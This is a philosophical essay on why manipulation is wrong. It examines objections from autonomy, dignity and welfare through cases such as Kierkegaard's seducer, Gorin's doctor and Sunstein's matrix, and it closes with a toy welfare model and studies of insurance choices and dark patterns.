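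Buss is arguing here partly against Barbara Herman, who wrote that deceived people act on desires that are not theirs "all the way down". According to Martin and Strudler, Buss takes this to mean that a desire is fully a person's own only if nothing outside her caused it. On that reading the idea cannot be right, since everyone who falls in love does so partly because of the person she loves, and her love is still her own.

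Buss discusses a case from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes deceives Cordelia about his love for her and his plans for their future, and abandons her once she has fallen in love with him. Cordelia believes that she has freely committed herself to him. Buss holds that Johannes has not violated Cordelia's autonomy. She can still say that he acted wrongly, but she needs another explanation of why.

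Buss's second argument is that people who value their autonomy would not always refuse to be influenced in such ways. A defender of the objection could deny this while accepting everything above. Buss replies that manipulation and deception are pervasive in human relationships and "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love. Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, quotes her description of courtships that start with a self-conscious glance and go on to feigned indifference, moonlit walks and carefully chosen music and poetry. Buss admits that nobody can prove that seduction is essential to many good lives, but she finds it highly plausible that most mutual love requires some manipulation and some deception about one's intentions and character. If she is right, a woman who refused all such influence to protect her autonomy would probably have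 to do without romantic love, and it is hard to see why reason would require that.

### Choosing on false beliefs

Buss's first argument shows that manipulation usually leaves people with a choice, but the objection from autonomy requires only that the choice be less their own. To defeat the objection, she also needs the claim that seeing a choice as justified is enough to make it fully autonomous, which Martin and Strudler deny.

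Martin and Strudler imagine that scientists have secretly put your brain in a vat and feed it experiences of ordinary life. Each morning you choose pancakes for breakfast and see the choice as justified, but there are no pancakes and you have no mouth. Martin and Strudler think you clearly do not choose your pancakes autonomously. They infer that the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice expresses what she wants, and the less autonomous it is.

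They allow two exceptions, in which a mistake does not make an action less autonomous, and illustrate both with Columbus sailing for India. If he knew he might be wrong, he was taking a reasonable gamble. If he had ignored the best evidence on an astrologer's advice, the error would have been his own fault. Cordelia's error fits neither exception. She was not to blame for it, and though love is always something of a gamble, Johannes was not engaged in the kind of courtship she thought he was.

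The principle gives good reason to think Cordelia's choice was less than fully autonomous, but the exception for fault seems too generous to manipulators. Many customers who opted in to the overdraft programs could have read about the fees first. If not doing so was their fault, the principle implies that the banks' letters did not reduce their autonomy. Martin and Strudler could reply that when a bank exploits a customer's carelessness, the error is not wholly the customer's fault, but they would then need a way to divide responsibility between the two.

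The principle is also not specific to manipulation. Martin and Strudler say that your choice of pancakes would be less autonomous than one might like even if you had fallen into the vat by accident. So they add an argument about trust. Once Cordelia believes Johannes wholeheartedly, she has put him in charge of her beliefs about the matters her decision depends on, and he betrays her. This argument makes Raz's idea that one person's will can be subject to another's more precise. It fits confidence tricks and false friends better than credit card advertisements, which few people trust so completely.

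The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a simpler reply. False beliefs may leave a person's values and reasoning intact, but they make it harder for her to achieve ends she chose autonomously, which is plausibly a loss of some form of autonomy. Buss could answer that a snowstorm might also keep the traveler from reaching Pinsk, and nobody would say the storm made her less self-governing. But the storm only blocks her plan, whereas the man at the fork gets her to defeat it herself by following his directions. That difference seems important, though it may have as much to do with how he uses her as with her autonomy.

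This dispute is partly about how broadly to define autonomy. According to *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, standard accounts hold that neither false beliefs nor irrational attitudes in themselves prevent people from acting autonomously, which favors Buss. The paper argues, however, that autonomy depends on responding to reasons. If that is right, seeing a choice as justified is not enough to make it autonomous. But then a woman who misjudged a lover when no one had deceived her might also be less autonomous, and we would still need to explain what a manipulator adds.

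### Love and other welcome manipulation

Defenders of the objection can answer Buss's second argument by saying that the manipulation an autonomous person would welcome is not the wrongful kind. They then have to distinguish wrongful manipulation from the welcome kind without just listing the cases they approve of.

Martin and Strudler hold that deceiving someone does not violate their autonomy if the deceiver reasonably sees himself as acting for their sake, does not see himself as correcting a defect in them, and aims at a good that they will share and that depends on the deception. In their example, a soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband. At her request, you tell him you need his help at the airport, and he is delighted to find her there. Martin and Strudler think certain kinds of seduction also pass this test. In Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, Beatrice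 and Benedick pretend to scorn love and each other until their friends stage conversations for them to overhear. Each hears that the other is supposedly desperate with love, and they end up married. Johannes fails the test because he plans to deny Cordelia the love he offers as soon as he has won her.

The test gives sensible results, but it is hard to combine with Martin and Strudler's other principle. The husband's false belief about why he is going to the airport is neither his fault nor a gamble, so by that principle his choice to go is less autonomous. They can say you reduced his autonomy without violating it. But then how much autonomy someone loses does not settle whether anyone wronged him, which concedes much of what Buss claimed.

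They also observe that a man with stern views about honesty might resent the surprise, and that their test could hardly justify deceiving him. This suggests that whether the deception is acceptable depends partly on what he would accept. Tillman's account of ethical seduction also depends on the other person's wishes. He thinks people want to control their desires but also enjoy giving up some of that control. An ethical seducer engages desires the other person already has. He may strengthen positive feelings that she is out of touch with, or ease inhibitions that keep her from what she freely desires. Good seduction, on this account, still seems to be guided by her own desires, which is one way of caring about her autonomy. The danger is that the seducer decides which of her inhibitions are the problem.

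*Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* accepts Buss's view of ordinary seduction but still objects to Jeffries on grounds of autonomy. These positions are consistent, because romantic love is good evidence that respect for autonomy is compatible with some manipulation, but much weaker evidence that autonomy has nothing to do with why some manipulation is wrong.

### The student and the abusive partner

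If manipulation were wrong only because it reduces autonomy, manipulation that increased autonomy would not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. In one, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers and makes her better at critical self-reflection. In the other, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away.

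The two cases increase autonomy in different ways. The teacher gives the student new abilities and options but doesn't carry out any decision of hers, whereas Irving helps Tonya keep to a decision she has already made. If autonomy is the ability to reach one's own goals, Irving's case is the stronger example, since Tonya's goal was to leave. But both women lose some autonomy when they act on someone else's scheme, however much they gain later, if autonomy means independence from another's will.

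Some defenders of the objection may accept that neither the teacher nor Irving does anything wrong. It seems plausible that neither acts wrongly on balance, especially Irving. But most people would think it better if he could keep Tonya away by honest means, and this preference is hard to explain if manipulating her is not even pro tanto wrong.

Defenders can instead say that Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy briefly but increases it overall. The brief loss explains why honest means would be better, and the overall gain explains why he may still manipulate her if there are none. Similarly, a painful injection may be worth having even though the pain is a reason to prefer a painless one.

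This works if Tonya would otherwise have decided for herself whether to go back. But suppose her temptation is a panic her partner has trained into her over the years. She is already on her way to the door and not assessing anything. Irving guilt-trips her about her sister, who helped her move out, and Tonya stops and sits down. She was probably no less autonomous at any moment than she would have been without him. He replaced panic with guilt, and the guilt at least led her back to her own decision. Many people would still prefer that he had calmed her down honestly. Defenders could say that even in a panic she might have recovered her judgment unaided, and that Irving took away that chance. But if she had no such chance, a short-term loss of autonomy can't explain why people would prefer the honest approach.

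The student's case raises a different problem. If only the amount of autonomy matters, the teacher may manipulate her every term, as long as each class gives her more autonomy than the manipulation takes away. A student who discovered this after graduating would probably not feel that her overall gain in autonomy made the manipulation acceptable.

DeGrazia and Millum distinguish two ways in which autonomy matters. Being autonomous is usually good for people and may be part of living well, and in this sense the teacher benefits the student. But an autonomous person also has the right to make certain decisions herself, including foolish ones. They compare this right to sovereignty. Darwall (2006) points out in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that "autonomy" originally meant a right of self-government that states assumed, and that English speakers began to apply it to individuals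 only in the nineteenth century. An army that invaded a country and left it with better institutions would still have violated its sovereignty.

On this view, the student had a right to choose the narrower education, and the teacher infringed that right however much the student gained. DeGrazia and Millum treat rights violations as pro tanto wrong, so Irving's action could still be justified on balance. They also mention a view on which competence depends on the kind of decision. If so, a ten-year-old may have no right to choose her own classes, while a university student does. That seems to match how differently we would judge the teacher in the two cases.

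This is a better explanation than the short-term loss, but it assumes more. DeGrazia and Millum say that an influence does not violate a person's right to decide if the method is permissible, as giving someone compelling reasons is. So to conclude that the teacher violated the student's right, we must already know that her method was impermissible, and we cannot learn that from how much autonomy the student gained or lost.

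### Wrongs that the objection misses

The objection is most convincing when someone uses lies or hidden influence to settle an important decision that belongs to another person. Cordelia had good reason to complain that Johannes had taken such a decision from her, and would have had even if she had been happier afterward. The objection is less convincing when manipulation leaves a person's assessment intact. The parent who buys a phone to avoid another month of nagging has judged the situation accurately and acted on his own values. If his son has treated him badly, it is probably for some reason other than a loss of autonomy. Greenspan argues that autonomy is not such a central concern in small-scale personal relationships, though it places important constraints on them. Jacques, whose cousin James argued him out of his faith in order to inherit his money, had also reflected as well as anyone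 could. James wronged him horribly, but it is hard to find a point at which Jacques stopped choosing for himself.

Failed manipulation raises a further difficulty. Suppose the father in Nebraska makes his speech about old age and sacrifice, and his child sees through it and stays at home. The speech has not made the child's decision any less autonomous, yet the child may still resent the attempt. A defender can say that it is wrong to try to reduce someone's autonomy, as it is wrong to shoot at someone and miss. This reply covers attempts to distort a person's judgment, but a father who sincerely thinks that guilt is the right response may not be trying to distort anything.

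Other victims have little autonomy to lose. A nurse might amuse himself by playing on the fears of a man with advanced dementia, persuading him each evening that he must guard the door. The man may no longer be able to direct his life by his own values, so the nurse can hardly be taking that control from him. Frightening the man is wrong for obvious reasons. But if the nurse used flattery instead and the man enjoyed it, many people would still think the nurse wronged him by treating him as a plaything.

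## The objection from dignity

The objection from dignity holds that manipulators fail to respect the people they manipulate, whether or not they change what those people do. The father in Nebraska can insult his child with his speech even if the child sees through it and doesn't visit him.

In his 2025 book, Sunstein lists an insult to dignity separately from the loss of agency. His 2015 essay describes the insult as humiliation, because the manipulator treats a healthy adult like a child or a puppet. There he quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about what nudges do to the self-respect we invest in our own choices, flawed as they often are, when other people manipulate so many of them for what they think is our good. Sunstein considers this overstated as a complaint about nudges but a fair question in many other contexts.

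The objection cannot depend on people feeling humiliated, because most victims of successful tricks never find out, and the man with dementia enjoys the nurse's flattery. Sunstein thinks children and people with dementia have a weaker objection to manipulation than others do, since parents and caretakers manipulate them all the time, partly for their own good. But he adds that dignity and autonomy still limit what caretakers may do. A nurse who manipulates a patient for his own amusement seems to go well beyond those limits.

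### Never merely as a means

The objection is usually based on Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means roughly the capacity to set oneself ends and act on reasons. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to drive and has her own purposes in doing so.

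In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. Kant says that the lender cannot possibly agree to this way of dealing with him. Christine Korsgaard, in "The Right to Lie" (1986), and Onora O'Neill, in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), develop the remark into a test, that you treat someone merely as a means if you act toward them in a way they could not agree to. The test is whether they *could* agree, not whether they would. The lender might gladly have given the man the money, but he can't agree to a false promise while he believes it, and if he knows it is false and hands over the money anyway, he is making a gift. According to Korsgaard, people can agree to something only if they know what is going on, which deception prevents, and have some power over it, which coercion takes away.

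Gorin's case of Dr. Rasmussin shows how the test applies to manipulation without an outright lie. The doctor has already decided not to give Ms. Jackson the treatment. To avoid hurting her by refusing, he tries to get her to turn it down herself by telling her that 10 percent of patients die. To agree to this, she would need to know that he chose the figure for its effect on her and that she will not get the treatment even if she says yes. But his plan could not work if she knew this, because she can't turn down a treatment that she knows nobody is offering. She therefore could not agree to what he is doing, and he treats her merely as a means of avoiding a painful conversation.

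This verdict holds whether or not the doctor is right to save the treatment for other patients, and whether or not Ms. Jackson would have accepted an honest refusal. It would also hold if she had insisted on the treatment despite the figure, because he would still have tried something that she could not agree to.

The test is less clear about open pressure. The parent of the nagging teenager knows what is going on. He has some power, since he can refuse the phone, but he can't refuse the nagging. If the nagging fails the test for that reason, a single unwelcome request might fail it as well, because nobody can refuse a request before hearing it. We would have to decide how much power over a conversation people ought to have, which the test doesn't specify.

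The objection may also condemn harmless secrets. A husband who goes to the airport and finds his wife home from Iraq could not have agreed to that surprise in advance without spoiling it. O'Neill holds that people need to be able to agree to the fundamental features of what others propose, not to every detail. The husband can agree to a marriage that includes surprises, as poker players agree to bluffing without knowing who is bluffing. But almost any proposal passes this test if we describe it generally enough. Ms. Jackson, for example, could agree to her doctor "choosing his words with the hospital's other patients in mind".

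Some readers of Kant look instead at the agent's principle and ask whether it makes his use of another person conditional on her consent. If you would have called off the surprise after learning that the husband hated surprises, you have not used him merely as a means. Dr. Rasmussin fails this version too, because nothing in his plan depends on what Ms. Jackson would accept.

### Levers, tools and fools

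Claudia Mills thinks manipulation is disrespectful because of the manipulator's attitude to reasons. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". An honest persuader offers a reason because she thinks it supports her conclusion. If the other person shows that it doesn't, she has to think again, whereas a manipulator only has to find something else that works. He treats the other person as a device to operate rather than as someone who might correct him.

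This explains why you could object to the sound advice in Gorin's Trust Me, which a man gives you only to prepare you for a lie. But it seems too harsh on the freelance fundraiser who wrote a truthful script because it sells. He also regards reasons as levers, yet Valerie has little to complain about, since everything he says helps her decide. Perhaps he is slightly disrespectful and we overlook it because she loses nothing. Or perhaps a bad attitude insults someone only when it affects how she is treated.

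In Kant's discussion of respect, Thomas Hill finds the idea that we should try to reason with others instead of manipulating them by nonrational techniques. Since this is a duty to try, it applies whatever the outcome. If the father in Nebraska says he is lonely, asks for a visit and listens to the answer, he has fulfilled the duty even if his child stays away.

T. M. Wilkinson's phrase "tools and fools" combines two complaints that can arise separately. A nagging teenager treats his parent as a tool but not as a fool, since he expects the parent to work out what will stop the nagging. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient to get him to take his medicine isn't using him as a tool, but she doesn't trust him to decide sensibly. People may object to being used as tools because it subordinates their purposes to someone else's, and to being treated as fools because it dismisses their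 judgment. Marcia Baron's account of manipulativeness allows for both objections. Sunstein quotes her view that it is a vice because of its "arrogance and presumption" and because manipulative people are too quick to resort to ruses.

### Renzo on co-opted agency

Massimo Renzo makes the Kantian charge more specific by arguing that a manipulator uses the victim's capacity to deliberate and act on reasons. Iago uses Othello's capacity this way, whereas someone who hides behind a stranger in a gunfight uses the stranger's body. Renzo writes, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the manipulator co-opts the victim's practical agency and turns it "against itself" to serve the manipulator's ends. The manipulator therefore uses as a mere means a capacity central to humanity, which Kant said nobody may use that way. Buss had argued that manipulation leaves autonomy intact because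 it depends on the victim's own choices, but for Renzo this dependence is part of the wrong.

Honest persuaders depend on other people's agency too. The charity worker needs Valerie to think about people in need before she will give. Renzo can distinguish manipulators from honest persuaders because, on his definition, a manipulator also gets the other person to respond inadequately to her reasons. The charge therefore has the same problem as the definition about which reasons count. If Jacques responded faultlessly to his reasons when he gave up his faith and his life, James did not turn his cousin's agency against itself, even though he used it for a terrible end.

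Paternalistic manipulation, which is meant to benefit the person manipulated, looks like a counterexample. When Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, he seems to serve her ends, not his own. Renzo replies that such a manipulator makes the other person's happiness his end, but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends. He imposes his own end on her, which is that she achieve her goal.

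People may abandon their goals, as the reply says. But a friend who honestly reminds Tonya why she left also wants her to achieve her goal, and imposes nothing on her. The difference must be that Irving's method does not let Tonya choose whether to keep to her decision. In paternalistic cases, then, the complaint about being treated as a fool seems stronger than the complaint about being used as a tool.

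In the version of the case where Tonya is in a panic, a loss of autonomy could not explain why people would prefer that Irving calm her down honestly, but the objection from dignity can. If he calms her down, he treats her as someone who will soon be able to decide for herself, whereas if he guilt-trips her, he treats her only as someone to steer away from the door.

### Does respect require cold argument?

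Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if we owe people respect as agents of that kind, we may have to conclude that only coldly intellectual persuasion is acceptable. A parent who appeals to a boy's feelings by asking him to imagine losing his own toy would then be insulting him.

Kantians don't have to accept this. They can say that reasoning with someone includes helping her feel how important something is, as long as the speaker thinks it is that important. The possible-agreement test supports them, because people can usually agree to an emotional appeal. A donor may know that a charity is showing her a child's photograph to move her, and be willing to look at it because she thinks the child's situation ought to move her. But Janice could hardly agree in the same way to her father making her feel guiltier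 about Brazil than even he thinks she should.

Respect also leaves room for play. Sunstein observes that some manipulation is a form of play, "undertaken with a smile and a wink", and he speculates that people who intensely oppose manipulation in every form lack a sense of humor. A woman who teases her friend into dancing doesn't treat him as a fool if he is in on the joke. But a manipulator can use a joking tone to make a serious objection look petty, so the friend has to be free to say no without being mocked for it.

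### What makes it an insult

On one understanding, to insult someone is to give her less respect than she is owed. If so, "manipulation is wrong because it is insulting" means that manipulation is wrong because it withholds respect that is owed, but this does not explain why manipulation withholds respect. The phrase "does not respect" caused the same problem in Sunstein's later definition.

The best reply is to describe the insulting treatment without using a moral term. We could say that a manipulator acts on a low opinion of someone's judgment, treats that judgment as an obstacle, and tries to get what he wants without having to satisfy it. The low opinion alone need not be insulting, since such opinions are often accurate and harmless. An employer who sends a reminder about the retirement plan assumes that some workers will forget to enroll, but nobody should feel insulted by that, and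 the reminder leaves the decision with the worker.

We can establish whether someone treated another person's judgment as an obstacle before deciding whether doing so was wrong. The description fits the father in Nebraska, Dr. Rasmussin and most guilt trips. It also fits police who trick a kidnapper, so treating someone's judgment this way cannot always be wrong. A defender of the objection still has to argue that people are normally owed better, and Kant's idea of humanity provides one such argument. It would not convince someone who doubts that rational agency has this special standing, but the explanation is no longer circular.

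### Friends, applicants, advertisers and officials

Behavior that would be disrespectful in one role may be acceptable in another. Sunstein imagines a woman who has studied the psychology of social influence and plans to use it to get her friends to do certain things. She would be treating them as instruments, which is inconsistent with friendship because friendship is not mainly instrumental. A job applicant may use the same psychology to make employers like him, since both sides understand that their dealings are instrumental. Sunstein would still object to the most egregious techniques.

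Sunstein gives advertisers and political campaigns similar latitude because everyone knows what they want. In one of his examples, a candidate's advertisement shows unflattering photographs of an opponent while frightening music plays and an announcer reads accurate quotations out of context. Sunstein expects campaigns to have manipulative features, but he doesn't think voters have consented to every imaginable form of manipulation.

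Government officials must meet a stricter standard, because in a free and democratic society the public is ultimately sovereign. They may present their preferred options favorably, but the more manipulative the presentation, the more reason citizens have to object. Sunstein thinks officials might use citizens as puppets even for public-spirited ends, so good intentions do not by themselves make manipulation acceptable. A politician would therefore have to give up some of her campaign methods once in office.

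Roles affect what people know, and therefore what they can agree to, so these cases don't show that convention alone decides what is acceptable and dignity adds nothing. A viewer who knows that a commercial is trying to sell her a car can discount the glamorous couple getting out of it. Someone reading a government health notice may assume that it tells her what she needs to know, so she is less able to discount the word "triple". Advertisers and governments must both respect their audience, but respect requires more of them when the audience has less reason to be on guard. This also explains why a subliminal commercial would be unacceptable even from an advertiser, since knowing what he wants doesn't help the viewer resist a message she can't see.

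Patricia Greenspan gives relationships a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between two people, and those terms vary with the kind of relationship. This fits the woman who manipulates her friends, and it explains why spouses may play little tricks on each other that would be offensive if a doctor played them on a patient. It explains less about the man at the fork in the road, whose only relationship with the travelers is that they asked him the way.

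The terms themselves can also be unfair. Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation especially to women, at least where women cannot openly pursue what they want. Both partners in a marriage might understand that the husband makes the decisions, that the wife gets her way by coaxing him, and that he keeps her in line by playing on her fear of being left. Neither violates the terms, but he still seems to wrong her. Greenspan could answer that only fair terms count. We would then need a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the relationship, and the dignity of the people in it is an obvious candidate.

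### Part of welfare or independent of it

Sunstein left open in 2016 whether dignity is a component of welfare or an independent value. His 2015 essay describes two ways it could be part of welfare. In the narrow one, violations of dignity count only if they affect people's experiences, for example by making them feel humiliated. A note mentions the broader possibility that welfare itself includes dignity and autonomy, so that an insult could make someone's life worse even if she never felt it.

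The difference matters most when the victim never finds out. Suppose the student whose teacher manipulated her into a class enjoys her new career and never learns of the manipulation. On the narrow view, the teacher's disrespect does not count against the manipulation at all. It seems wrong that disrespect should matter less the better someone conceals it. The view also gives manipulators a reason to hide what they do, because people who discover manipulation often hate it. Sunstein warns that hidden manipulation may come to light, but that risk only gives manipulators a reason to hide it well.

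If welfare includes dignity in the broader sense, the student lost something, but that loss is weighed against her gains, and a good enough career makes up for it. This view also implies that, other things being equal, the teacher should manipulate one student if doing so stopped two colleagues from manipulating theirs, since there would be fewer insults to dignity in total.

If dignity is independent of welfare, the student can accept that she is better off and still have a complaint, just as someone whose insurance pays out more than a burglar took can still object to the burglary. The teacher may also have to refrain from insulting her even if two other students suffer the same insult as a result. This does not make manipulation wrong in every case. An official who exaggerates a danger to save thousands of lives might be justified on balance, but he would still have had a reason to try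 an honest message first, even if nobody would ever have discovered the exaggeration.

The man with dementia is a hard case for all three views. On the narrow view, the nurse's flattery doesn't wrong him, because he enjoys it. A welfarist who takes the broader view can say that being someone's plaything is bad for him, but has to explain how, when he likes it and will never know. Someone who thinks dignity is independent of welfare doesn't have to explain this, but has to say why disrespect matters when it makes nobody's life go worse.

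## The welfarist objection

A welfarist can condemn manipulation only if she has reason to expect people to fare worse when someone gets around their judgment, because she doesn't consider that wrong in itself. Sunstein gives two reasons to expect this. People usually know more about their own interests than a would-be manipulator does, and anyone who manipulates when he could have persuaded is probably serving his own interests.

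### What choosers know

The argument about knowledge goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill defended the harm principle, under which society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for his own good. In passages that Sunstein quotes, Mill calls the individual "the person most interested in his own well-being" and credits ordinary people with "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". A society that overrules them has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the particular case. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly based the argument for liberty chiefly on our "irremediable ignorance" of most of what other people know.

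According to Sunstein, choosers have unique access to their situations, constraints and tastes. Janice knows how long she has wanted to see Brazil, how badly she needs a rest and what else she would do with the money. Her father may know more than she does about crime in Brazil, but he can tell her what he knows.

Mill and Hayek were mainly concerned with coercion, so their point does not obviously apply to manipulation. Outsiders can also give ignorant advice, and neither of them objected to advice. But Janice can check advice against what she knows. If her father tells her that Brazil is dangerous, she can discount the warning because she will be staying with a friend in a quiet town. If guilt makes her cancel, her knowledge of the trip does not affect the result. Manipulation can therefore waste a person's knowledge much as coercion does, even though it leaves all her options open.

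Mill's remark about general presumptions applies especially to large-scale manipulation. Suppose a savings plan is best for 60% of workers, and officials use a frightening advertisement to push everyone into it. However much the officials know about workers in general, they will steer the other 40% wrong. An honest leaflet would let those workers notice that the plan doesn't suit them.

### Suspicion about motives

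In the other argument, Sunstein asks why the manipulator did not give choosers honest information, since someone who cares about them should prefer to do so if it serves them better. The manipulator may be promoting his own interests, though Sunstein accepts that there are sometimes better explanations, such as a lack of time, or a chooser who is a child or very ill.

How much we can learn from the choice to manipulate depends on who is manipulating. Within families, people often manipulate each other out of love or worry, as Janice's father does, so manipulation there is weak evidence of selfishness. We already know that a salesman wants the money. We may learn more about the product from his manipulation, because a seller whose product would look good to a fully informed customer has less need to keep her from thinking about it.

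Self-interest also affects what people leave unsaid. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) presents an economic theory, informed by Mill, about outsiders who can intervene in another person's choice and who care partly about getting their own way. Such an outsider benefits when a mistake leads the chooser toward the option he prefers, so he may leave her uninformed, which the paper calls "paternalism by omission". A doctor who favors surgery, for instance, might not correct a patient who overestimates its success rate.

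The same theory counts somewhat against treating self-interest as disqualifying. It shows how a partly self-interested outsider who is better informed can still try to bring about the choice a person would have made with full information. Welfarists therefore have no reason to demand pure motives, as long as the outsider's interests don't conflict too much with the chooser's.

### Manipulation as theft

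Sunstein thinks we can regard a self-interested manipulator who gets someone's money as a kind of thief, who takes it without real consent. The banks' overdraft letters fit this description well. In *Preventing Theft*, the epilogue to his book on manipulation, Sunstein (2025) adds that people lose time as well as money when they buy goods they wish did not exist. He also mentions "sludge", friction that manipulators impose on people for their own benefit. An example would be a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel.

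In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) makes this claim only about certain cases. Janice's father takes nothing from her for himself. The father in Nebraska gains a visit, but few people would call that stealing.

The comparison is imperfect even for sellers, since their customers usually get something in return. A customer who pays $100 for a service worth $40 to her has lost only $60. A welfarist who counts everyone's interests also has to include what the seller gains. The customer's money has gone to the seller, so the welfarist has to explain where welfare is lost.

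A welfarist can point to several losses. Customers who pay overdraft fees are often short of money and probably need what they pay more than the bank's shareholders do. Banks spend money designing the letters, customers spend time guarding against them, and some of the bank's effort goes into a service that people value at less than it costs to provide. A welfarist objects to burglary on much the same grounds, so the comparison with theft still holds. But most people think burglary is wrong mainly because the burglar takes what belongs to someone else. Some of the force of the word "thief" comes from that idea, which is about rights, not welfare.

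### A rule of thumb

None of this makes manipulation wrong in every case. Sunstein imagines a manipulator like an idealized parent, who cares only about the people he manipulates, knows everything he needs to know and never makes mistakes. Welfarists should celebrate this manipulator, although people who discover the manipulation may hate it, and their distress counts as a loss. Real manipulators are seldom like this. Sunstein concludes that for a welfarist, the norm against manipulation is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors when a manipulator is both informed and well-meaning.

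An invented example illustrates how such a rule could be worth having. Suppose that someone left to herself finds her best option with probability *p*, and that a manipulator steers her to it with probability *q*. Finding the best option is worth *G* more to her than missing it. She may also discover the manipulation and resent it, at an expected cost of *D*. Manipulation then makes her better off on average only if

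(*q* − *p*)*G* > *D*.

Let *p* be 0.7, *G* be 1,000 and *D* be 50. The table shows the result for three manipulators.

| Manipulator | *q* | Gain or loss from the choice | Result after resentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and well-meaning | 0.9 | +200 | +150 |
| Well-meaning but ill-informed | 0.6 | −100 | −150 |
| Self-interested | 0.3 | −400 | −450 |

The second manipulator has no bad intentions but does harm because he knows less than the chooser. He is like the officials whose savings plan suited only 60% of workers.

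Now suppose that only the first and third kinds of manipulator exist and that nobody can tell them apart in advance. If a fraction *s* are of the first kind, a rule permitting manipulation benefits choosers on average when 150*s* − 450(1 − *s*) is greater than zero, so *s* must exceed 75%. If 70% of manipulators were informed and well-meaning, manipulation would improve most people's prospects, but the rule would leave choosers worse off by 30 each on average, because each bad manipulator does three times as much harm as a good one does good. Permitting manipulation might also attract more bad manipulators.

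These results depend heavily on *p*. If choosers find their best option only 40% of the time, the first manipulator produces a gain of 450 and the third a loss of only 150, so permitting manipulation does more good than harm once more than a quarter of manipulators are of the first kind. The case for the norm therefore weakens as people get worse at choosing for themselves.

The formula also compares manipulation with leaving someone alone, but the manipulator could often inform her instead. Suppose that clear information would raise her chance of choosing well from 0.7 to 0.85. The first manipulator would then gain her only 50 more than information would, and the expected resentment would cancel that gain. Even a well-informed manipulator may therefore benefit her little more than honest help would.

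### Sunstein's matrix

Sunstein combines the welfarist considerations with autonomy and dignity in a two-by-two matrix. It sorts cases by whether the manipulator is benign and informed and by how manipulative the act is. His verdicts, paraphrased, are as follows.

| | Benign and informed | Malign or uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low degree of manipulation** | No welfarist objection; autonomy and dignity may allow it too | Wrong |
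| **High degree of manipulation** | No welfarist objection, but autonomy and dignity count against it | Seriously wrong |

Sunstein puts many government agencies and ordinary companies in the top left cell, because they present themselves attractively without manipulating anyone egregiously. His top right cell contains foolish or venal statements that leave people some room to deliberate. Some governments fit the bottom left cell, perhaps especially when they run graphic campaigns. The bottom right cell contains self-interested or venal officials, mostly in undemocratic systems.

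When the manipulator is benign and informed (the left column), the welfare verdict is the same in both rows, so only autonomy and dignity can make a highly manipulative act worse. In the right column, a welfarist also has a reason to care about the degree of manipulation, because a weak appeal leaves people some chance to use what they know and reject a bad option, while a strong one does not.

The phrase "malign or uninformed" groups together people who may do very different amounts of harm, such as an ill-informed aunt and a swindler. It also gives motives more weight than a strict welfarist can. A malicious salesman who happens to talk a customer into the right car makes her life better. For the strict welfarist, his malice matters only because malice usually leads to worse results.

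Ordinary companies are also self-interested, so their place in the top left cell needs explaining. Sunstein thinks consumers are unlikely to lose much in a market that works well, because competition limits how much firms use manipulation and how well it works. But he expects poor information and behavioral biases to keep competition from doing this in at least some markets.

### Whether choosers know best

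Health insurance gives an unusually clear test of how well people choose, because one plan can be worse than another for everybody. Suppose two plans differ only in their price and their deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to pay. The first plan has a deductible that is $250 lower, but it costs $500 more a year. An employee who chooses it will be at least $250 worse off, however ill or healthy she is. Economists say the second plan dominates the first.

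In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the insurance choices of 23,894 employees at a large American company. The company had priced its plans so that nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated in this way. Most employees chose a dominated plan, which cost them the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. Employees with low incomes were more likely to choose one, and most employees did not move to a better plan the following year. Follow-up experiments suggested that the main cause was a poor understanding of insurance, rather than the number of plans.

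In the illustration's terms, *p* was below one half, even though the employees had a great deal at stake and nobody manipulated them. This is strong evidence against the claim that people always choose best for themselves, but weaker evidence against Mill, because the employees' private knowledge hardly mattered. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can see that a dominated plan is worse without knowing anything about the employee's health or tastes. The value of Janice's trip, by contrast, depends mostly on things that she knows and her father doesn't. The study suggests that outsiders can know best where a choice is technical and people's tastes make little difference.

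It also does not show that employers should manipulate anyone, because the company could have withdrawn the dominated plans or told employees plainly which ones would cost them more.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested deliberate attempts to influence people's choices through dark patterns, which are website designs that confuse or pressure users into decisions they might not otherwise make. They offered representative samples of American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted in the control group, which could simply accept or decline. About 26% accepted in a group that saw mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked as recommended, and had no equally simple way to decline. About 42% accepted in a group that had to get through more screens and obstacles to refuse.

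The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so differences in taste cannot plausibly explain such large gaps. Either many people in the control group wrongly turned down a good plan, or many in the other groups accepted one they did not want. The second explanation is much more likely for a dubious plan. The experiment therefore shows that choosers are easily led, which weakens the premise that they know best. It also shows how much a self-interested designer can exploit this, which strengthens the case for a norm against manipulation.

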